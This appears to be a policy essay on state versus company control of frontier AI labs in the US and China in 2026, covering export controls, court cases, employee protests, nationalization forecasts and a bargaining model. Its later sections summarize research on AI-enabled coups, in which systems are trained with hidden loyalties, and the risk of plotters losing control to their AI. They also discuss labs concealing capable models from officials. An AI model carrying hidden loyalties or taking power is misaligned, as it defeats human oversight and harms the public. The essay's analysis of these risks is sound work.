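Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion, but Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. While investigating it, officials had reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China. The Japanese export-control center CISTEC thinks Order 841 now gives such bans an explicit legal basis (*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, 2026). Moving its headquarters abroad had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, because its founders could still be found in China and its technology had originated there.

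Chinese officials can also stop a sale by restricting the export of the technology involved. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) is a translation of the official list, which bans some exports outright and restricts many more. In August 2020, when Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added technology for personalized recommendations to the restricted part of the list. ByteDance then needed a Chinese license to sell its algorithm abroad.

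DeepSeek releases its model weights free worldwide, and officials have so far allowed it. They could presumably try to use the same export rules to block a future release.

### Can Beijing command any company at will?

One side of the debate holds that private ownership in China is close to a formality. Observer contrasts Washington with a Beijing that "waits on neither markets nor legislatures". The best evidence for this view is how regulators treated Alibaba. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, they halted the stock-market listing of its payments affiliate, Ant, which was about to raise around $37 billion. The next spring, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. A lab with a few hundred employees is unlikely to defy officials who can do that to one of the country's most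 valuable companies.

Skeptics accept that Beijing has this power but doubt that it can easily get what it wants. Private companies needed years of reform to win even small military contracts, and state-owned companies are still protected from competition for most major weapons. Labs also want foreign customers, who may leave if a lab looks like part of the military. Local governments follow their own interests too. Sichuan Tengden, for example, received money from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi, both outside Sichuan, and in July 2025 Xi complained that provinces were all rushing into AI and computing projects.

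The Cairo Review adds that a state takeover could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. It predicts that Beijing will steer labs through money, standards and computing power, and will seize one only if there is a crisis or steering fails.

Suppose DeepSeek trained a model that could break into most of the world's computer networks. The two views differ on who would make the decisions in the first few weeks.

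| Decision | If Beijing commands at will | If control is slow and negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Party leaders approved the run and set its aims | Liang chose to start it, and officials learned of the results later |
| Weights | The security services take a copy at once | DeepSeek keeps them while agencies argue over who should have them |
| Release | Party leaders forbid it | Liang may publish the weights before officials understand what they can do |
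| Permitted uses | The army and intelligence services come first | The lab serves its customers while the army negotiates |
| People | The state assigns researchers to the project | Researchers need permission to travel but choose their employer |
| Computing power | Officials allocate the chips | DeepSeek bargains with cloud companies and local governments |

Hardly anyone on either side expects Liang to overrule Xi once Xi knows about the model and understands it. The two sides mainly disagree about how long that would take. Until then Liang would have real authority, because he would know what the model could do and the officials would not. If the lab publishes its weights, it might do so within a few days, and after that it would matter little who had authority over the model.

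The record so far fits the second view better for ordinary decisions. DeepSeek chose its own investors, reduced the state fund's role and kept publishing models. But the leadership had no strong reason to take any of these decisions away from it. Meta's attempt to buy Manus did affect one of the leadership's priorities, and officials intervened even though Manus had already moved to Singapore. A better test would be whether DeepSeek withholds the weights of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and whether Liang or an official makes that choice.

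### Courts, reasons and the right to refuse

Some of these powers resemble American ones. Both governments control technology exports and have used those controls against their own companies. China also has a rough counterpart to the Defense Production Act, a 2010 mobilization law that lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a mobilization. But US export rules cover the transfer of technology, National Law Review notes, while Order 841 lets officials stop a person who knows the technology from leaving the country.

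The largest difference from the United States is in the courts, where Anthropic won one of its two cases against the US government. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, and they sometimes win ordinary cases. But Chinese law bars courts from reviewing acts of state in defense and foreign affairs, and a decision to block a foreign investment on security grounds is final. Judges are also under the Party's leadership. Alibaba did not contest its fine and promised to comply.

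The U.S. and Chinese governments differ less than they might seem to in how openly they give their reasons, since Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was private. But that letter soon led to a lawsuit and questions from Congress. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply when Bloomberg asked about the travel limits, and the people who described the limits asked to stay anonymous.

Chinese AI companies can also refuse military work if they do it quietly. Nobody has to bid for an army contract, so a company that prefers commercial customers can choose not to. An open refusal like Anthropic's would be far more dangerous. DeepSeek did forbid military use "in any way" in the license for its V3 model, released in December 2024. A month later, it released its next model, R1, under a standard license that allows any use. It gave no public sign that the army had asked for the change.

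## Who decides under each arrangement

In both the United States and China, a lab may have a right that it cannot safely use. For each decision, the table therefore names who has the right to make it and whose choice takes effect. If these differ, a slash separates them, with the holder of the right first. A cell without a slash means they are the same.

| Arrangement | Training | Weights | Release | Permitted uses | People | Computing power |
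|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defense contract | Lab | Lab / Pentagon and its cloud providers, for deployed copies | Lab to the public, Pentagon on its own systems | Lab, for two forbidden uses / Pentagon | Lab | Lab |
| Security clearance | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab / agency running the model | Lab hires, government clears | Board / cleared managers, for secret work |
| Defense Production Act order | Lab | Lab | Lab | Unsettled / whoever runs the model | Lab / staff, who can quit | Government / cloud company |
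| Export-control order (June 2026) | Lab | Lab | Government for foreigners, lab for Americans / government for everyone | Lab | Government for foreign staff, lab for others | Lab |
| White House Accord | Lab | Lab | Lab / lab, under threat of an order | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Public money | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Owner and tenant, by contract / the same, unless a state cuts off power or chips |
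| GOCO laboratory for AI | Government / contractor's researchers | Government | Government | Government | Contractor / researchers, who can leave | Government / contractor, day to day |
| DeepSeek in China | Lab | Lab / state too, if it asks | State for public chatbots, lab for weights | State for public chatbots / anyone with a copy | Lab hires, state permits travel | Lab / suppliers of approved chips |

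Two rows are partly guesswork, because no government has used the Defense Production Act to compel an AI lab and no GOCO laboratory trains frontier models.

Most gaps between formal and practical power have one of two causes. In some cells, the party with practical power has the copy of the model or the machines it runs on. The Pentagon could have ignored Anthropic's two restrictions because Claude ran where Anthropic couldn't see it. In other cells, the party with practical power knows more. A GOCO laboratory's researchers would settle much of a model's behavior while choosing its training examples, whatever officials had approved. The export-control order is an odd case, which went further than its wording because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans.

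The first row would look different for Google, which in April 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, but Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Information reported that the contract says Gemini is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without adequate human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Reuters could not verify these terms. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon decides which uses are permitted, both formally and in practice.

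### Two decisions

Suppose a lab trains a model that finds thousands of serious software flaws and shares it with a few companies that repair software. The government wants to use the model to attack foreign networks, but the lab refuses to supply it for that purpose. Or suppose another lab wants to release a model to the public, but officials think it is dangerous.

| Arrangement | Refusing to supply the hacking model | Releasing the dangerous model |
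|---|---|---|
| Defense contract | Lab prevails, unless the Pentagon already has a copy | No answer |
| Security clearance | No answer | No answer, unless the weights are on a state-run system |
| Defense Production Act | Unsettled | No clear power to forbid it |
| Export controls | No answer | Government can stop it within hours |
| White House Accord | Lab prevails | Lab prevails, but risks an order |
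| Public money | No answer without special terms | Government prevails only if it holds a veto |
| GOCO laboratory | Government prevails | Government prevails |
| China | State prevails once it knows | State prevails if it acts before the weights are public |

The American government can stop a release much more easily than it can obtain a model. Its best legal tool for getting the hacking model from an unwilling lab is a rated order, which a company may refuse if it doesn't supply the item. A lab could rely on that exception if it had kept the model to itself. If it had already shared the model with repair companies for defense, it would find it harder to refuse to supply the model for attacks, because officials could argue that it already provides the service and must now provide it to them first.

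The government might also not need the model. A list of unrepaired software flaws would be useful for months, and the software companies that receive it may be easier to persuade than the lab. Chinese officials already expect companies to report such flaws promptly, and they penalized Alibaba for failing to do so.

Whether officials can stop a risky model after its release depends on how the lab distributes it. If the lab serves the model from its own computers, officials can get it taken offline the same evening with a letter like Lutnick's. If the lab publishes the weights, they have to know about the risk before release. The 30 days of early access in Trump's June order would give them time, but only if the lab takes part. The invitation to share models early is therefore most useful to officials who are prepared to follow it with an order.

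### Three patterns and their exceptions

States generally have the most power over release, access and use, and less over the direction of research. The GOCO laboratory fits this pattern least well, since the government would own everything and approve each large training run. Even there, scientists can help choose the mission, as Edward Teller did when he campaigned for Livermore. A government can slow research by withholding chips, but this doesn't determine what researchers try next. DeepSeek is a more important exception, because neither Beijing nor the company has much power over how people use weights they have already downloaded.

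Labs also usually know more about their models' capabilities than governments do, but on a classified network, only the Pentagon knows what it asks the model to do. OpenAI recognized this problem in February 2026, when it wanted its own researchers with security clearances to track how the government used its models, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

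The executive acts faster than courts or Congress. Judge Lin first blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. That was quick for a court, but the whole export-control episode lasted only 18 days. Her final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. The 1952 steel seizure fits this pattern least well, because a district judge ruled against Truman in three weeks and the Supreme Court in eight. Even so, the government already had the mills by then. It could give them back almost unchanged, whereas a court cannot restore a month of lost sales or make a rival forget a trade secret. The executive is also much slower when it has to build something. The Federation of American Scientists expected a laboratory for testing models to take 18 months to set up.

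### Courts

Courts have removed the broadest measures against Anthropic, including Hegseth's boycott, but have deferred more to the government on its narrower decision to exclude the company from the Pentagon's supply chain. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and read unclear wording in the government's favor because of national security, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow mandatory procedures as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

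The ruling may affect companies that never go to court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier can avoid this by dropping its restrictions before anyone threatens it, and no judge would review that decision.

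Courts also can't act unless someone sues. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it has no reason to sue, and a person whom an agency tracked with Gemini would probably never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-surveillance law because the people who sued couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

### Congress

Congress can deny the executive money without waiting for a lawsuit. The administration has requested $46 billion in its 2027 budget for government-owned AI infrastructure, 50% more than it has committed to equity deals, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That infrastructure would let the Pentagon run models without renting computers from a company that might object. The administration wanted to pass the money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple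 majority in the Senate. But Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on January 3, 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports.

Passing new rules is harder. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported some progress in July, and advocates hoped to put limits on military AI in the annual defense bill. One group wanted a "five-second rule" to give a person at least a few seconds to think before approving an AI weapon's action. But a July 14 vote to bring the Senate's version of the bill to the floor failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a final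 bill.

The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican help. By November 12, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 Senate seats. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats can still call hearings, subpoena documents and refuse to fund a program, none of which needs the president's signature.

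### The FTC and the states

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The commission can seek civil penalties for deceptive practices, such as a lab exaggerating its safeguards. But its power comes from consumer-protection law, which has little to do with how the Pentagon uses a model.

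The FTC's independence is also in doubt, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of Trump's AI task force. He could use what the subpoenas reveal to inform the task force, or go easy on labs that cooperate with it. State attorneys general do not answer to the president. Eight of them sued OpenAI the day before Engadget published *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

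### Investors and suppliers

Investors did not make Anthropic give in. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on November 19, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next morning Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares traded about 10 percent below their first-day close, Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but they were already sliding, so Michael may not have caused the fall. Still, shareholders mostly care about revenue, so they would probably press a lab to drop a restriction that lost it too many customers, and they have little reason to object to a profitable secret contract.

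Cloud suppliers could refuse to run a model they thought dangerous, but in practice they are hardly independent. Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, and Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the export-control order. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also accepted "any lawful purpose" terms from the Pentagon. Keith (2026) writes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC began an inquiry in 2024 into how partnerships between cloud companies and labs affect competition. The FTC's current investigation concerns consumers instead.

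### Project Maven and the letters of 2026

Staff have stopped a military contract once. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage and help select targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Google removed those exclusions in February 2025.

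When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10. Some employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

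On April 27 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed. Google signed the deal that week. It said it was proud to support national security and mentioned logistics, translation and the defense of critical infrastructure.

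Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had tried to negotiate better terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), written under the name turntrout, he says he drafted 25 pages of alternative contract language and that over 250 colleagues signed his petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but this is impossible to test. Dean later left, though Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

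DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in protest over Google's military work for the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Others resigned too, and some who stayed feared that criticism would damage their careers, according to *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026).

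*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why Google staff have less influence than in 2018. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and managers hope that AI will replace more of them. After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that people had used to organize. Its rivals have signed similar contracts, so it can argue that refusing would only put it at a disadvantage. The April letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, though Google is now roughly twice the size it was then.

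The technology has also changed. Engineers could refuse to work on Maven and move to another project, but those who improve Gemini improve it for the Pentagon as well as for hospitals, and can avoid the military work only by leaving.

Protest still has some effect on terms and on particular weapons projects. After criticism from staff and customers, Altman apologized for OpenAI's "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. In February, Google left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Critics of staff protest can fairly object that engineers are unelected too, though this is a stronger objection to employees deciding how the military fights than to their deciding where they work.

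### When state and company agree

The government and a company restrain each other when they want different things. Anthropic's lawsuit brought officials' emails into court, and Lutnick's order led members of both parties to ask how the government tests models. Neither would have happened if Anthropic had signed in February or quietly withdrawn Fable 5.

When a government and an AI company agree, both may escape restraint. At Rocky Flats, the government wanted plutonium and the contractor wanted its bonus, and neither examined the waste closely. Under the White House Accord, every auditor's report similarly goes to the company's own board. State attorneys general can still sue without federal permission, and reporters have obtained parts of secret contracts, but these checks depend on somebody noticing a problem.

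Suppose the agency in the earlier example, which wants to track several thousand residents, runs Gemini on a classified network. Its lawyers decide that the tracking is lawful and that an analyst's approval counts as adequate supervision. If a filter blocks the requests, Google has to help adjust it. Google has no veto and may never learn what the requests are for, so its engineers have nothing specific to protest. The residents don't know about the tracking, so they cannot sue. The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate, although Trump dismissed one in January 2025. The most likely outside check is a congressional committee asking, in closed session, what the agency does with the model. From January, Adam Smith and Jack Reed, the Democrats in line to chair the two armed services committees, can ask that without waiting for a leak.

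## How control may shift as AI becomes decisive for national power

The disputes of 2026 were over models a government could do without for a few months. Officials may later face a model they expect to decide wars, or one that does most of the research on its own successor. Forecasters disagree about who would then be in charge. Some expect the state to add controls gradually, and others expect it to launch its own project. A third group thinks companies will stay in charge under state rules, and a fourth warns that a few officials and executives could rule together.

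### Control that grows step by step

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted soft nationalization, in which the US government gains more control over AI labs without necessarily owning them. They argue that Washington will want this control because private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and the government cares a great deal about keeping its military and technological lead. But taking over the labs would invite lawsuits, frighten investors and perhaps damage the innovation that made the labs worth controlling. Officials can get most of what they want through security rules, licenses, board seats and limits on computing power, so Cheng and Katzke expect them to combine such measures as their worries grow and to take ownership only as a last resort.

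An essay in the Cairo Review gives a newer version that puts the steps in order but assigns no probabilities. Officials first make sure they can see what labs are doing, through testing and reports on large training runs. They then decide who may use or release the riskiest models. After that, they bring labs into secret development work and claim priority on computing power. They seriously consider a takeover only if all this fails or a crisis hits. The essay lists four events that could speed up the process: a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a model, and a Chinese breakthrough.

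The events of 2026 match the list of steps better than their order. Claude was already on classified networks in 2024, while Biden's reporting rule, an early step toward visibility, was no longer in effect by the end of January 2025. In June 2026, Lutnick's order came ten days after Trump had made testing voluntary, and it lasted 18 days. Officials were mostly reacting to whatever had just gone wrong. The Cairo Review allows for this, since it expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

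The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any new contract, rule or subsidy can count as another step. A fairer test is whether controls outlast the crisis that produced them. By early December, Anthropic's supply-chain designation under Section 4713 and its promise of early access were still in place, but Hegseth's boycott and the license requirement had ended. The shift could slow if foreign customers switch to Chinese open models because they think Washington can cut off American ones at any time.

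### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks partial measures won't be enough. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would make existing arsenals obsolete within years.
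2. Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, will convince officials of this.
3. Private labs cannot keep Chinese spies out, and competition pushes them to take risks with safety.
4. No democracy will let a chief executive command its most powerful weapon.
5. The government will therefore take the lead.

He doesn't think this requires state ownership. Labs and cloud companies might join the government in a venture that works like a defense contract, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He compares the change of mood to March 2020, when American politicians went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending trillions of dollars on it.

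The third premise supports having the state help the labs more clearly than having it command them. Harris and Harris, who are sympathetic to a national project, say the country must fix its labs' security problems whether or not it launches one. Some of those problems are in data-center parts made in Chinese factories, which would still be there under a new chain of command.

Aschenbrenner defends the fourth premise by pointing out that constitutional checks on the American military have worked for centuries. But one check he mentions is that generals refuse illegal orders, and an AI system that replaces officers may not refuse them. He also concedes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

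The history he cites also gives reasons to doubt the timing. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research at first, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, imagines the US government partnering with a single company, the leading AI lab. After Chinese spies steal the lab's model weights, the government gets more involved, and the lab's leaders sign a contract to stay on good terms with the president. In one of the two endings, a committee of company leaders and government officials oversees the lab's superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland caution that "much of this is guesswork".

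Mythos and the summer's break-ins by AI agents were something like the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner predicted. By early December 2026, the government had responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. It had also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which could help house a national project, but nobody had merged the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a congressional commission on China had already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. The response so far suggests that alarming cyber abilities alone don't produce a reaction like the one to Covid, though it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose deadline is still a year or two away.

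### What eleven forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a three-hour online session in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy made numerical estimates on this question. They gave private estimates, read each other's reasons, looked at historical data, debated, and then estimated again.

They had to imagine that someone in the United States builds an AI system by the end of 2035 that makes the best research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. The question was whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. To count, the government had to meet both parts of a definition:

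- It decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model.
- It acquires the finished model and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

On average, the participants put the probability at 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts said 40 percent and the forecasters 28.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% |
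| One private contractor, working voluntarily | 9% |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Private lab taken over midway | 4% |
| Private lab under legal compulsion | 3% |

Participants preferred the consortium mainly because it would draw on several companies' expertise without making officials choose just one. If the government did lead, they gave an average 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge. Multiplying that by their average estimate of the chance that the government would lead gives about a 16 percent chance of a military or intelligence project.

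The historical average was higher, at 59 percent. The organizers had classified 35 American innovations into five categories and weighted each category equally. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and dangerous uses, but only 23 percent of past AI breakthroughs. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, most of them only slightly. Four participants thought the U.S. government would prefer a supporting role, and four thought the technology might arrive before the government could organize itself.

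The result is uncertain partly because it averages the views of only eleven people. Discussion hardly changed their minds, so the average covers unresolved disagreements. There is also little evidence on how accurate such exercises are over a decade. The definition of a project matters even more, because the other 66 percent includes futures in which the state has a great deal of control. A government that could halt any training run but never did, and received no copy of the model, would not count. Neither would one that demanded a copy once the model was finished, which three participants considered more likely than a project.

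Nothing in 2026 comes close to meeting this definition. The Pentagon ran copies of Claude but had no say over training, and Lutnick's order stopped a release without giving the government the model. In 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at just 13 percent, but its question was somewhat different.

### Companies in charge, under state rules

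In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AI development in companies that investors worldwide can own. The host government could still block dangerous models and require protection against spies, but it would promise not to seize the company or single it out for punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks the present system is roughly like this, so his proposal is partly a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course.

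He relies on two main premises. The first is that property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AI. The second is that pension funds, foreign states and powerful families that own shares will resist a government takeover of the company because they would lose money.

Bostrom admits that the second premise is weak. Defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying and by putting factories in important congressional districts. An AI company with enormous profits and few employees would be an easier target, especially if voters blamed it for their lost jobs. He suggests keeping some weights and data centers abroad, or even letting a group of foreign governments jointly shut down American data centers if the US government seizes the company. Giving foreign governments that power would probably alarm American officials enough to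 make them seize the company sooner, and keeping copies of the weights in several countries would give spies more opportunities to steal them.

Bostrom accepts that ordinary rulemaking can't keep up with very fast progress, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials working inside the company. That much supervision would be hard to distinguish from soft nationalization. He would reply that the company and the government would each still have a veto, which wouldn't be the case in a state project.

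The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes all state control, including shareholdings. It argues that officials would pick winners, that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that a government with a stake in a lab could pressure it to change what its models say. Its best example is US Steel, where the government used its golden share to keep a plant running. R Street would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Its case against state ownership is good, but it gives officials little reason to expect that a private lab can stop a foreign intelligence service.

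Some labs want a federal framework too. OpenAI's June blueprint would turn laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI would then face one main regulator instead of many.

In 2026 companies still decided whether to train models and, in most cases, whether to release them. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November also spread its ownership, as Bostrom would like. But investors protected the company less than his argument requires. Amazon, one of its largest investors, gave officials the report that led to the June order, and the listing gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly.

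### A small group from both sides

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a worse possibility in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need soldiers, officials and technicians, who could block the attempt if enough of them refused to help. If AI systems can do those jobs, a would-be ruler needs far fewer people. The few executives, politicians or generals who control the best systems, acting alone or together, might train them to obey particular leaders, hide such loyalties inside them, or keep the strongest abilities to themselves. The paper does not claim that this is the likely outcome.

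A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the plotters might lose power to their own AI. They would have to trust it with the takeover and couldn't easily have people oversee it at the same time. This risk makes a coup less attractive to a careful plotter, though it gives everyone else little reassurance.

Some evidence from 2026 pointed to close ties between AI companies and the US government. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The Cairo Review says that Anthropic's engineers work inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China. R Street quotes David Sacks warning that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

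A small group can rule together only if its members mostly agree and outsiders can't interfere. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its cases, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress. These events suggest that the labs and the government were closer than before but still far from a single group. Open quarrels are easier to detect than secret agreements, however, so this evidence can't rule much out.

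### A bargain in numbers

A simple model shows why the outcome depends so much on circumstances. Suppose a lab and a government disagree about who controls the release of the lab's next AI model, and full control is worth $D$ to either of them. If talks fail, the government punishes the lab, causing it an expected loss of $H$. The lab also withholds its AI model, and the government loses $v$ each month until a willing rival catches up, after $L$ months.

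Let $x$ be the share of control that the government gets in a deal. Compared with failed talks, the government gains $xD+vL$ from the deal and the lab gains $(1-x)D+H$. If they split the gains evenly, as Grossman and Hart assume, then

$$x=\tfrac12+\frac{H-vL}{2D}.$$

Let $D$ be $50 billion. The government threatens a sanction that would cost the lab $40 billion and has a 50 percent chance of being upheld in court, so $H$ is $20 billion. Going without the model costs the government $2 billion a month. The scenario in *AI 2027* puts rivals three to nine months behind the leader, and the table uses both ends of that range.

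| Situation | Lab's expected loss if talks fail | Government's loss if talks fail | Government's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival three months behind | $20 billion | $6 billion | 64% |
| Rival nine months behind | $20 billion | $18 billion | 52% |
| Nine-month lead, and automated research makes each month worth $6 billion | $20 billion | $54 billion | 16% |
| Nine-month lead with automated research, but officials have a copy that saves them two-thirds of the loss | $20 billion | $18 billion | 52% |
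| Nine-month lead with automated research, and frightened officials threaten far more | $70 billion | $54 billion | 66% |

A more important AI model raises $v$, which helps the lab. It also gives officials a reason to use harsher measures and judges a reason to allow them, which raises $H$ and helps the government. The formal model does not determine whether $v$ or $H$ rises faster.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows both effects. In February, it had little bargaining power because $L$ was near zero and a rival was ready to step in almost at once. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported that Altman was already telling his staff about a possible deal with essentially the limits Anthropic had wanted. In April, Mythos gave Anthropic a lead, and the White House was soon holding friendly talks with the company, which the Pentagon had just blacklisted.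 In June, officials frightened by the same kind of abilities took Fable 5 offline, and Anthropic made promises to get it back.

The bargaining model predicts that the government and an AI company will always reach a deal, because both lose without one, but the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to reach one in February. Hegseth may have cared more about setting an example for the other labs than about this one contract, and Anthropic cared about principles that are hard to assign a value to. The model also treats the government as a single actor, although the White House and the Pentagon wanted different things in April.

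### Hidden models

Labs can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so officials may bargain without knowing what they would lose. Suppose officials think a lab is three months ahead of its rivals, but it is nine months ahead and has automated research. The officials expect to get 64 percent of the control, while the lab knows how much they need it and expects to give up only 16 percent. Talks could easily collapse over that gap.

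The lab could close the gap by showing officials the model. If they stay calm, the government's share falls to 16 percent, but if they panic, it rises to 66 percent. Once talks have begun, the lab does better by showing the model unless it is at least 96 percent sure that officials will panic. Before talks begin, the lab does best if nobody in government thinks to ask, so it has a reason to keep quiet about its best model for as long as it can.

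### When models do the research

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. The Cairo Review said this might be less than a year away, but that nobody has clearly defined when such a process starts.

Automated research would probably widen the leader's advantage at first, since the lab with the best model would also have the best researcher. It would also leave everyone else less time. With a system like the one in the forecasting workshop, the 30 days that Trump's June order allows for government testing would equal about ten months of work on algorithms at the old pace. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's designation, which would equal about five and a half years. (Chip factories and power plants would not speed up as much.)

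But automating AI research would also take away one of the lab's best protections. A government that seizes a model today still needs the lab's researchers to build the next one, and they can quit. If the model does the research, the government might need only a copy of the weights and enough chips, which it could probably get with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. A lab that has already put its best weights on a government network might then have given the government the means to build later models without it.

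Officials who had a copy of the model would still be limited by how many chips they had to run it. If the lab kept running the original on ten times as many machines, the government's version would soon fall behind. Taking over the lab's data centers would solve that problem but cut off the hospitals and businesses that use the same machines, and they would complain to Congress.

Automation would also make staff protests less effective. Google gave up its Project Maven contract after staff protested in 2018, probably because it needed employees like them. If a lab needs only a few dozen people to supervise its models, both the lab and the government that buys from it can ignore a staff petition.

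### When officials find out

Aschenbrenner writes that the question about a government project is "not if but when". Officials who understand what is coming two years ahead have time to secure the labs and train people to interpret the results. If they learn of it only in the middle of rapid automated progress, spies may already have the model weights, and officials will have to improvise.

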